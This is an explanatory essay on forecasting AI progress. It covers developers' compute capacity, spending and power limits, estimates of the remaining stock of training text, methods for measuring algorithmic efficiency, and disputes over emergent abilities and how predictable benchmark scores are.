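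Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold in two years. Its power use grew 9.5-fold, and more efficient chips accounted for the remaining factor of 1.8. The first-year growth rate is uncertain because a power figure rounded to 0.2 GW could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW.

For the other leading developers the evidence is thinner. Here are Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, with the evidence behind each:

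| Developer | Million H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | A guessed share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | A memo by OpenAI, cloud spending, known data centres |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | A guessed share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its known data centres |

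The estimate of Anthropic's capacity rests largely on a figure from its competitor OpenAI, which told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW, roughly three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. OpenAI also had a reason to describe its rival in a way that suited its investors, though it's not obvious whether that would raise or lower the number.

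### Why the unit matters

An H100-equivalent measures a chip's arithmetic speed, but a chip's performance also depends on memory. To generate each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters and a record of the preceding text from memory. That record can become very long for an AI agent, a model that carries out a long task in many steps. The chip then spends much of its time waiting for memory, so doubling its arithmetic speed may hardly help.

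Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for this kind of work had grown 4.6× in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic had grown 2.6×. If both rates lasted three years, the first would grow nearly 100-fold and the second about 18-fold. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, treated processing performance as a strong proxy for the compute available to run models as well as to train them. One year of data is too little to assume that these growth rates will last, but it suggests that processing performance is a rather weak proxy for the compute available to run agents.

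The unit used to measure chip supply also affects forecasts of a shortage. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* concluded that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, and that agents with long records would run short first. Given the same chip shipments, a forecaster who measured supply in 8-bit operations would expect a worse shortage than one who measured it in agent work.

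Arithmetic is still a good measure for the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text, but reinforcement learning depends more on memory.

### Why forecasters count fleets as well as models

Until about 2025, researchers mostly measured individual training runs. Developers have since become more secretive about those runs, but publicly traded chipmakers still have to report their revenue, and large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

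Final training runs also use only a small share of a developer's chips. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users, after giving research a larger share in 2024. An analyst who tracks only training runs would miss this shift and most of the spending on compute.

A company's stock of chips also limits how large a training run can be. If OpenAI had used every chip it had at the end of 2025 for a single 100-day run, at a typical 30% of peak speed, the run would have reached about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP. This assumes a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second for each H100-equivalent. A run that kept to the trend of 5× annual growth would have needed 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. That would have taken nearly all of those chips, or about a quarter of OpenAI's compute if it quadrupled again in 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI did such a run, but they can calculate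 this ceiling even if OpenAI doesn't disclose its runs.

The number of chips a developer has sets only a loose upper limit on the compute it uses for training, because it could buy a million more chips and use them all to answer customers' questions.

### Money, power and packaging up to 2030

Five-year forecasts of compute depend on how long this growth can continue. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so the largest sites of 2028 are mostly under construction or planned, and forecasters can look them up. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest in November 2026, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Epoch AI also found that the record for a single site had been doubling every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, it would reach about 6 million by January 2028. Unless a larger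 site appears, growth at the biggest sites will slow, although developers could spread a training run over several sites.

So far, a lack of electricity hasn't stopped anyone from building larger sites. The power supply of the largest site has doubled every ten months. OpenAI expects its total to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power use would grow 2.5× a year, a little slower than in the previous two years, when it tripled annually. According to Epoch AI, a site that Amazon built for Anthropic, with 1.1 GW of power and about 700,000 H100-equivalents, cost $35 billion. At that price, the 10 GW that OpenAI would add would cost more than $300 billion.

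An AI chip consists of a processor, or logic die, with stacks of fast memory beside it. Specialised factories join these parts in a step called advanced packaging. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, memory and advanced packaging limited production in 2025, not the supply of logic dies. An estimate of output based only on the number of dies would therefore have been too high.

Money looks like the tightest limit over a longer period. The large cloud companies are increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. Multiplying that by price-performance growth of 49% gives 2.5×, which is also the rate at which the capacity sold has been growing. Total spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of American GDP. The table starts from $1 trillion in 2027 and assumes that price-performance keeps growing by 49%:

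| Spending after 2027 | Growth in capacity sold, per year | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 1.5× | $1 trillion |
| Grows 70% a year | 2.5× | $4.9 trillion |
| Grows 170% a year | 4× | $19 trillion |

OpenAI's compute has been growing about 4× a year, and it can keep growing that fast for a while even if the industry's total can't. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's illustration, if two companies together start with a 20% share and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. Sustaining 4× growth would then cost roughly the amount in the table's last row, more than half of today's American GDP, which is possible only if AI has already transformed the economy.

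This appears to conflict with *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned from Epoch AI. The report extended the trends in compute, power and data to 2030 and, in Epoch AI's summary, judged each potential bottleneck "likely to be surmountable". The commission is a reason to check that conclusion carefully. But the report considered what the current trend would need to continue and whether anyone could supply it, while the later analysis adds that investors would have to spend on a scale that stops making sense soon after 2030 unless AI earns the money back. A forecaster can accept both, and expect compute to grow quickly for several more years and then more slowly.

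### Estimating the stock of text

Sevilla ranked data below compute because he thought developers with more chips would find the text they needed. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues had already compared the text that language models would need with the text that exists, to estimate the year when the models would need all of it.

There were two projections of demand for training text. One extended the historical trend, in which the largest training set doubled in size every 15.8 months and reached about 2 trillion words in October 2022. The other started from forecasts of training compute and used the scaling-law result that the best dataset size grows with the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute calls for ten times the text.

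For supply they made five estimates, because nobody has counted the words on the internet:

| What they counted | Estimated stock in 2022 (words) |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 9.6 × 10^13 |
| Websites in search indexes | 2.2 × 10^14 |
| YouTube, Twitter, blogs and similar platforms | 4.4 × 10^14 |
| Everything internet users write | 2.0 × 10^15 |
| All recorded speech and writing | 1.5 × 10^17 |
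| Combined estimate | 7.4 × 10^14 |

The largest estimate is about 1,500 times the smallest, and each is a product of rough guesses. For YouTube, the researchers took 500 hours of video uploaded each minute, assumed that between 5% and 50% of it contains speech, and multiplied by 9,000 words an hour to get between 0.13 and 1.3 trillion words a year. They trusted the two largest estimates least. They thought a company like Google could very likely obtain about 10^14 words, and all the large technology companies together about 10^15.

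Most of that text is of poor quality, so they made a separate estimate for the kind developers preferred: books, scientific papers, code, news, Wikipedia and carefully filtered web pages. They added up the digitised books, papers and public code, several trillion words in all, and noted that these sources typically made up 30–50% of good training sets. Taking 3.6 trillion words as 40% of the total gave a central estimate of 9 trillion, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion.

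The dates come from counting doublings. Going from 2 trillion words to 9 trillion takes just over two doublings, or a little under three years, so the good text would run out in 2025. Going to 740 trillion takes eight and a half doublings, or 11 years, so all text would run out in 2034. When the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the inputs, the median date for good text was 2024 under both projections, and the median for all text was 2032 or 2040, depending on the projection.

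Because demand grows exponentially, a tenfold error in the estimated stock of text shifts the forecast date by only about four and a half years. The forecast is therefore not very sensitive to bad estimates of the internet's size, just as Cotra's dates changed relatively little despite huge differences between anchors, but it is still vulnerable to a mistake about which text to count.

### Why the date moved to 2028

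That mistake explains most of the revision. The new version, which Villalobos and his colleagues presented at a machine learning conference in 2024, covered only public text written by people. Its median estimate was that this stock would run out in 2028, with a likely range of 2026 to 2032.

Instead of adding up books and papers, the new version starts from the web:

**usable stock = pages in the index × text per page × share worth keeping × number of times a model can reuse it**

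As an illustration with round numbers, suppose search engines index 250 billion pages with 7,000 bytes of text each. At four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. If removing duplicates and junk leaves a quarter of them, or 110 trillion, training on each of those three times is equivalent to having about 330 trillion. The researchers' own central estimate was about 300 trillion.

Two findings led to the change. In 2022 the researchers had assumed that good training data needed a large share of curated sources such as books. Later experiments showed that well-filtered web pages could do as well or better, which raised the estimated stock of good text about fivefold. Other experiments showed that models could train on the same text several times without much loss, which multiplied the effective stock by a further two to five. Together the two findings increased the estimate at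 least tenfold. At the 2022 rate of growth in demand, a tenfold increase delays exhaustion by a little over four years, which moved the estimated date from 2024 to 2028.

The 2022 paper had noted among its limitations that someone might find automatic ways to pull good text out of poor sources, and that future models might need less data. The researchers couldn't put a number on either possibility, so neither affected the dates, which were what readers remembered. The abstract said good text would run out "soon; likely before 2026". The forecast was carefully measured, but it went wrong on its definition of "high-quality".

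The revision also narrowed the question to public text written by humans. That text could run out while private text, images, video and machine-written text remained plentiful.

### Synthetic data and training environments

In 2022 Villalobos and his colleagues noted that synthetic data, which AI systems generate, could make the stock of data "virtually infinite", but they were unsure whether it would be useful or affordable. Some early evidence was discouraging. In 2024 Emily Wenger described in *Nature* how AI produces gibberish when it learns from too much AI-generated data. A model tends to overproduce common patterns and drop rare ones, so a successor that learns only from its output starts with less variety and loses more of it.

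The danger is greatest when nobody checks the output. Software can check some kinds of work, such as programs with tests and formal proofs, so a developer can throw away the bad answers and train on the rest. Training environments apply the same idea to reinforcement learning. An environment gives the model a task, lets it act, and scores the result automatically. The model produces its own training data as it practises, so nobody has to write it beforehand.

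AlphaGo Zero generated its own games of Go, so it did not depend on a limited supply of human games. Language model developers who run short of text can similarly make up for some of the shortage by using compute to generate a model's attempts at tasks. The compute required depends on the length of each attempt, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length.

So a shortage of text has partly become a demand for chips, and Epoch AI's choice of headline statistics is consistent with this. Training data was one of five headings in its *Machine Learning Trends* (2024). By November 2026, the dashboard that replaced it had entries for new chip capacity, data-centre construction and price-performance, but none for data.

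Environments can also run short, but their supply is harder to estimate than that of text, which analysts can count in words or tokens. A thousand arithmetic problems that differ only in their numbers would count as a thousand tasks, but a model might learn less from them than from one difficult programming task with good tests. Environments are easiest to build where a computer can judge the answer, which is possible for much of programming and mathematics but much less of law, management or nursing.

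## Measuring algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure than chips or words, which can be counted directly, because it requires a comparison with what older methods would have achieved. If a 2026 model reaches some level of ability with 10^24 FLOP, its efficiency gain since 2020 depends on how much compute 2020 methods would have needed to reach the same level. That amount is usually unknown, because training a model that way would have cost far too much. Analysts therefore infer the gain from the models that developers did train.

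Researchers call this quantity a compute-equivalent gain. To estimate it, an analyst needs to know how much compute went into each model, how good the model is and when it came out. The release date is easy to find, but compute estimates are often very uncertain, and many tests of ability stop being useful within a few years, once the best models get nearly everything right.

### Holding performance fixed

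The simplest method is to pick a level of performance and track the least compute that reaches it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition at OpenAI. They chose AlexNet's level, which they measured as having the correct label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test images. For each later network they worked out how much compute it had used by the time it matched that score:

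**compute to match AlexNet = passes through the data × images per pass × operations per image**

Every network trained on the same 1.28 million images, so their training compute differs only in the number of passes through the data and the operations per image. AlexNet needed 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image, or 69.3 billion operations per image over the whole of training. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 4 passes at 0.39 billion, or 1.56 billion, which is an efficiency gain of 44×.

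Hernandez and Brown compared 16 networks. Besides AlexNet itself, five of them set a new record for the least compute:

| Network | Year | Passes | Billion operations per image | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
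| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

Over seven years, the compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy halved about every 16 months, the figure Cotra later started from. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold improvement over the same period. GoogLeNet did more arithmetic per image than AlexNet but needed far fewer passes over the training data. The ShuffleNets saved compute mostly by doing less arithmetic per image.

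This method requires few assumptions, and anyone with the code can repeat it. But its result depends on details that have little to do with algorithms. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, so if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30× instead of 44×. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how quickly a network adjusts its parameters. This often raised the measured efficiency by two to four times but made no meaningful difference to final accuracy.

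The measured gain also depends on the task and performance level chosen. On English-to-French translation, the Transformer used 61 times less compute to match a system from three years earlier, which implies a halving time of six months. VGG-11, an image network from 2014, ended up more accurate than AlexNet but counts as less efficient by this measure, because it used about 40% more compute to reach AlexNet's level.

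The method also leaves out progress made before any system reached the chosen performance level. Scaling up 2011 methods to match AlexNet might have taken an enormous amount of compute, and the 44× figure doesn't include the compute AlexNet saved. Hernandez and Brown thought new capabilities probably accounted for more algorithmic progress than the gains they could observe, so they considered their figure more likely too low than too high.

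### Fitting a statistical model

Language model researchers rarely retrain old systems to a fixed score, but they have long reported loss on the same few text datasets. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gathered results for more than 400 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on two Wikipedia datasets and the Penn Treebank. About 231 of them had a known release date, number of parameters and amount of training text.

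The researchers started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which loss falls as the number of parameters N and the amount of text D increase. They then assumed that better methods make a model behave as if it were larger, and had read more, than it really did. In the version they preferred:

**L = A ÷ (N × e^(gt))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(ht))^β**

Here t is the number of years since a base year, g and h are the yearly rates of improvement in the use of parameters and text, and the other letters are constants. The researchers searched for the values that best reproduced the reported losses. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted the losses of models they had left out of the fit.

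Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text, so improvements in the two multiply. For example, if effective parameters double every 24 months and effective text doubles every 13 months, effective compute doubles every 1 ÷ (1/24 + 1/13) months, or about 8.4 months.

That is also the doubling time Ho and colleagues found, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It implies a gain of 2.7× a year (interval 1.8× to 6.3×), which forecasters usually round to 3×. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000× (4.3 orders of magnitude), while training compute grew about a millionfold (6 orders of magnitude).

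The researchers called this extrapolation naive because no comparison in their data showed a gain of even 10,000×. They also had trouble separating their two explanations because newer models were also larger. A formula that overstates the effect of time can therefore fit the data nearly as well as one that overstates the effect of compute.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Loss on Wikipedia text is a poor measure of programming or scientific reasoning ability, so later estimates use test scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives each of 179 models a single capability score based on 38 benchmarks, using the approach behind the ECI. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and two of its researchers took part.

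Their main calculation begins with models from the same family, which share most of their methods and differ mainly in compute. Comparing them shows how much compute alone raises the score. Any further improvement in later models counts as software progress. The result is sensitive to the estimated effect of compute. Suppose ten times the compute adds 0.5 to the score, and a new model scores 0.4 higher than an older one trained with the same compute. The efficiency gain is 10^(0.4 ÷ 0.5), or 6.3×. If ten times the compute adds only 0.3, the gain is 10^(0.4 ÷ 0.3), or about 22×.

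The estimate of the effect of compute came from just 12 models in Meta's Llama families. The main result was an efficiency gain of 6× a year, while another way of fitting the data gave 20×. Tracking the least compute needed to reach fixed scores, as Hernandez and Brown had done, gave 10×, with individual results from 2× to 400×.

Anson Ho, who led both studies, later surveyed the field in Epoch AI's newsletter. The intervals around the estimates for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, ran from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho's best guess, which also covered post-training (everything after that stage), was 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He warned that his answer might vary from day to day.

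The fastest headline rate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher studied models from 2023 to 2025 and got a rate of 16× or 60× per year, depending on how he averaged his results. He expected 20× for the following year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
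|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 3× | 2–40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined score from many benchmarks | 6× | 2–50× |
| Anson Ho's guess | All training | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI's expectation | Cost of matching earlier models | 20× | 2–200× |

The last two ranges are 80% intervals and the others are 95% intervals. The first row's range is wider than the one Ho and colleagues published because it comes from a later calculation with updated data.

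The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Training on carefully chosen exercises can raise a model's benchmark scores a great deal without making it much better at predicting Wikipedia text. The 2024 study also left out post-training, which improves benchmark scores too. Models trained specifically for benchmarks may improve faster on them than on real work, so the benchmark estimates are probably somewhat too high as measures of general ability.

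Forecasts depend heavily on which of these rates is used. Over five years, a gain of 3× a year compounds to about 240×, and a gain of 10× a year to 100,000×. The rate also affects Epoch's limit on how long a training run should last. Epoch assumed 3× a year and got 8.6 months, while the same calculation with 10× gives about 4.6 months.

### The dispute over catch-up progress

Scher estimated catch-up progress, which is how quickly other developers become able to match an existing capability with less compute. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models' abilities that comes from better methods at a given level of compute. The accounting identity for effective compute requires the frontier rate, but the catch-up rate is more useful to a regulator who wants to know how soon small developers will match today's largest models.

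Followers can catch up faster by distilling the leader's model, which means training a smaller model on its outputs. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Someone must train the larger model first, so distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities but doesn't necessarily produce new ones.

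Scher took training compute from Epoch's database and ability from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index averages ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores (5, 10, 15 and so on), he picked out the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then drew a line through them. On the median line, the compute needed fell 16× a year. Averaging the lines with weights he chose himself gave 57×, which he rounded to 60×.

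The separate lines ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. The steepest began with xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week later and passed the same score, apparently using far less compute. Under this method, the difference counts as one week of progress, although the two companies had been working in parallel with different techniques.

One critic of the analysis argued that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B drove the high rates because their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which made the models easy for later ones to beat. The critic wanted separate figures for catching up with those models and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

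Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that the specific claim was wrong but still thought a method with such scattered results was unreliable. That seems fair for the 60× figure, which depends on the weighting and on a few steep lines. The median is harder to dismiss, though it may still overstate how much methods improved. Later models were more likely to have been trained for these tests and to use long chains of reasoning, which replace some training compute with compute used on each answer.

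Errors in the compute data can bias the result rather than average out, because the method looks for the least compute at each score. A model whose compute Epoch has underestimated can set a false record, while an overestimate usually has no effect unless the model was the first to reach a score. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates as high as 200× a year, until he corrected several such errors.

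Despite their disagreement, Scher and the critic made similar predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, scored just above 65 on the index with about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that within a year someone would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirteenth as much, but expected the index to overstate real catch-up progress.

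### Gains that grow with scale

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run, and none of these rates properly accounts for this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers and LSTMs, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and measured how much compute each design needed to reach the same loss.

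The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a loss it reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss, which takes more compute. Epoch AI's figures of 6.3× and 26× for the same comparison apparently come from an earlier version of the paper. In both sets of figures, the advantage roughly quadruples as compute increases about thirtyfold.

The efficiency gain from a new method grows with compute when loss falls more steeply with compute under the new method than under the old one. Suppose, for illustration, that loss is proportional to C^(−0.075) with the old method and C^(−0.1) with the new one, where C is training compute. At equal loss, the efficiency gain then grows as the old method's compute to the power 0.25. A gain of 10× at 10^18 FLOP becomes 100× at 10^22 FLOP, even without further algorithmic progress.

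Most later improvements to the Transformer, by contrast, helped by about the same factor at every scale tested. Gundlach and colleagues found this by comparing a modern Transformer with a "retro" version that lacked several improvements made after 2017. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains of the changes they studied gives 21.7× over the LSTM, but combining the changes produced only 7.9×.

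The researchers then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of the compute used by typical notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers improved efficiency by 352×, and dividing the compute budget between parameters and text as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended added a further 3.7×. All other changes together added 2.6×. These gains multiply to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year since 2012. In logarithmic terms, 88% of the total came from Transformers and the Hoffmann recommendation, whose benefits grow with scale.

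This makes it hard to defend a single rate of algorithmic progress. If a developer trains ever larger Transformers with the same recipe, the models' advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year in the researchers' extrapolation, while their advantage over a standard Transformer stays at 2×. An analyst could truthfully report rapid progress or none, depending on which old model they used for comparison.

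The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's separate contribution at only 6.6× for a run of 10^22 FLOP, compared with 352× here. Their formula barely allowed the Transformer's advantage to grow with scale, so some of that growth was probably counted in the yearly rate of progress, where it looks like a steady stream of new ideas.

The 352× figure is also uncertain because the experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, and the estimate extends the fitted lines by about four orders of magnitude. A small error in the slope for LSTMs would change the figure considerably. Gundlach and colleagues also found little research on how to scale LSTMs well, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

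A smaller study, Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), supports the general pattern with tests on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three improvements that help at any size gave a combined gain of 3.5×, while the published estimates he reviewed put the Transformer's gain at 10× to 50× at large scale. One of the three, FlashAttention, speeds up a calculation without changing the number of operations, so it isn't an efficiency gain under a strict FLOP definition.

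Tom Davidson objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few developers can afford the largest runs. Josephson replied that leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of H100s for "small" experiments, which is enough to reveal many gains that depend on scale.

For forecasters, this mainly means that the terms of the accounting identity are not independent. If much of the efficiency gain comes from running the same methods at larger scale, efficiency will grow more slowly when compute does, and a forecast that slows only the compute trend will overestimate progress.

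### Better data

Scale can't easily account for gains of 10× a year either. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs have a lot in common. Ho suggests in Epoch AI's newsletter that much of the remaining gain came from training data. Developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to carefully selected text, material written by experts and exercises generated by other models. AI companies now spend billions of dollars on data, which they would be unlikely to do if it brought no gain.

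The 2024 statistical model couldn't separate better data from better use of the same data, so it counted both as algorithmic progress. When a small model is trained on data generated by a larger one, analysts usually leave out the compute that went into producing that data, which makes the small model look more efficient than it was.

Nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gives a sense of the proportions. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Steven Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, split that 600-fold saving into rough guesses in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026):

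**6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600**

Leaving out the hardware gives 100×, or about 1.9× a year over seven years, which is well below most of the estimates in the table. This is only one comparison with one old model, and the split is guesswork, but it shows how much of an estimate of "algorithmic" progress can come from data.

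Byrnes also argues that insiders' estimates may count the same improvement twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has guessed that better algorithms and more efficient use of hardware are together worth about 4× a year. Suppose a laboratory buys more chips and utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers then restore utilisation to 60%, they might record a 1.5× algorithmic gain. But an analyst who calculates compute by multiplying chips, time, peak speed and utilisation has already included that gain, so multiplying compute by the algorithmic gain would count it twice.

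### Uneven laboratories and missing compute

The 2024 model also assumes that every laboratory's methods are equally good at a given date. Parker Whitfill pointed out that they aren't, and according to Ho, the true growth rate could be as little as one ninth of the estimate because of this error.

The size and direction of the error depend on which laboratories use the most compute. If those with the best methods also train the largest models, a formula that ignores differences in methods will credit some of their skill to compute and underestimate software progress. If laboratories with weaker methods compensate with extra compute, as Scher's critic thought had happened with Grok 3, the formula will underestimate the effect of compute and overestimate software progress. An analyst could correct for this with several models from each laboratory, trained at different scales and dates, but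 few laboratories publish enough of them. Whitfill's estimate with Snodin and Becker was 3× a year, the same as the figure he was criticising, though with an interval of 2× to 40×.

Post-training is harder still to measure because developers disclose little about it. Ho and a colleague estimated that early reasoning models gained about as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more pre-training compute. Individual post-training techniques studied in 2023 usually gave gains equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute. There is too little public data to turn these one-off gains into a yearly rate. Anthropic has used a figure of 3× a year for post-training, but called it informal and gave no reasoning for it.

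Analysts overstate algorithmic progress when they leave post-training out of the compute total but include its benefits in the test scores. If a developer spends as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training and an analyst counts only the pre-training, the missing half shows up as a twofold software gain. A one-time error of that size would hardly matter over a decade. But if the uncounted share keeps growing, as it did when developers scaled up reasoning models, the analyst will credit software every year with gains that came partly from more compute.

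## Do inputs predict what AI models can do?

Scaling laws let an analyst predict a model's loss fairly well, but people deciding whether to use a model or worry about it want to know which tasks it can do. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how well loss or compute predicts this.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tests on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. It called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". On arithmetic problems with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA did not improve until about 10^23 FLOP. Extrapolating from the small models would have led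 a forecaster to predict that larger ones would fail these problems too.

In another of their examples, the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of word meaning in context, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the reason. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times as much compute, and it passed the test. So greater scale was enough without a change in design, though nobody could have known that from GPT-3's results.

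Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jumps come from how researchers choose to score the answers. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit number and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right is p, its chance of getting full marks is p^10:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
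|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves steadily in the left column, while the score in the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. Quanta Magazine reported that when the three researchers gave partial credit on addition problems, larger models scored higher for getting more of the digits right, and the jump disappeared.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They measured loss on six of their emergent tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores were still at chance. But they couldn't tell from the loss at what scale the scores would jump. They also saw jumps on multiple-choice questions, where an answer can't be partly correct. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small models can reveal about large ones, takes the similar view that better metrics remove some but not all of the irregularity.

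Schaeffer's argument gives forecasters limited reassurance, because many useful tasks are pass or fail. A payment site that handles nine steps out of ten correctly doesn't work. Forecasters could use the smooth measure to predict the jump if they knew how many steps a task has and how reliability on each step improves with compute. They can know this for addition, but nobody has a list of the steps in building a website.

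Du and colleagues proposed defining emergence by a model's loss instead of its size, according to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). Under this definition, an ability is emergent if models have it below some level of loss and lack it above that level. This fits the idea of effective compute, but forecasters still learn where the threshold is only after a model has crossed it.

### One test or many

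David Owen of Epoch AI measured how well compute predicts test scores in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). He used results from eleven model architectures spanning five orders of magnitude of training compute, and extrapolated scores to models with ten times more compute. His predictions of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult and varied tasks, had a mean error of about 6 percentage points, compared with about 18 points for individual tasks.

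An error of 18 points is better than guessing, but when the curve predicts 50%, a score of 32% or 68% would be unsurprising. Averaging helps because tasks that do better than expected offset tasks that do worse. If the errors on 20 tasks were independent, averaging would reduce the error from 18 points to about 4 (18 divided by the square root of 20). Owen found an error of 6 points, which suggests that most of the errors cancel but some affect many tasks at once.

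In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They found that as loss fell, performance followed a simple curve on only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the rest, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy to show a usable trend.

Details of the experiment could also reverse the result. To compare models trained on different text, a researcher has to measure their loss on the same sample. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of answering questions in conversation. At a given loss, the RedPajama models looked better when the sample was web text, but the C4 models looked better when it was computer code. On a test of common-sense questions, one research team's models improved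 smoothly while another's improved and then got worse. The teams had used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences.

These results come from other teams' models, and Lourie and colleagues think better techniques might make the scaling more reliable. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, loss still tracks ability closely if the training text stays the same, even when researchers change the model's size or architecture. Developers can keep the text the same in their own experiments, but a forecaster comparing GPT-3 with a 2026 model can't, because companies have changed their training data repeatedly and rarely say how.

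*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) draws the same distinction between scores averaged over many domains, which follow smooth curves, and scores on individual tasks, which may improve, stall or get worse. The researchers trained a neural network to predict test accuracy from the loss on individual tokens, and it did 44% better than standard curves across 66 tasks. It needs data from the early part of each model's training, so it can help a developer decide whether to finish a run but can't forecast how a model will perform before training starts.

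Pooling therefore makes forecasts more accurate by changing the target from individual test scores to their average. A forecaster can predict that this average will rise by about 10 points and still not know whether the model will be able to do a particular job.

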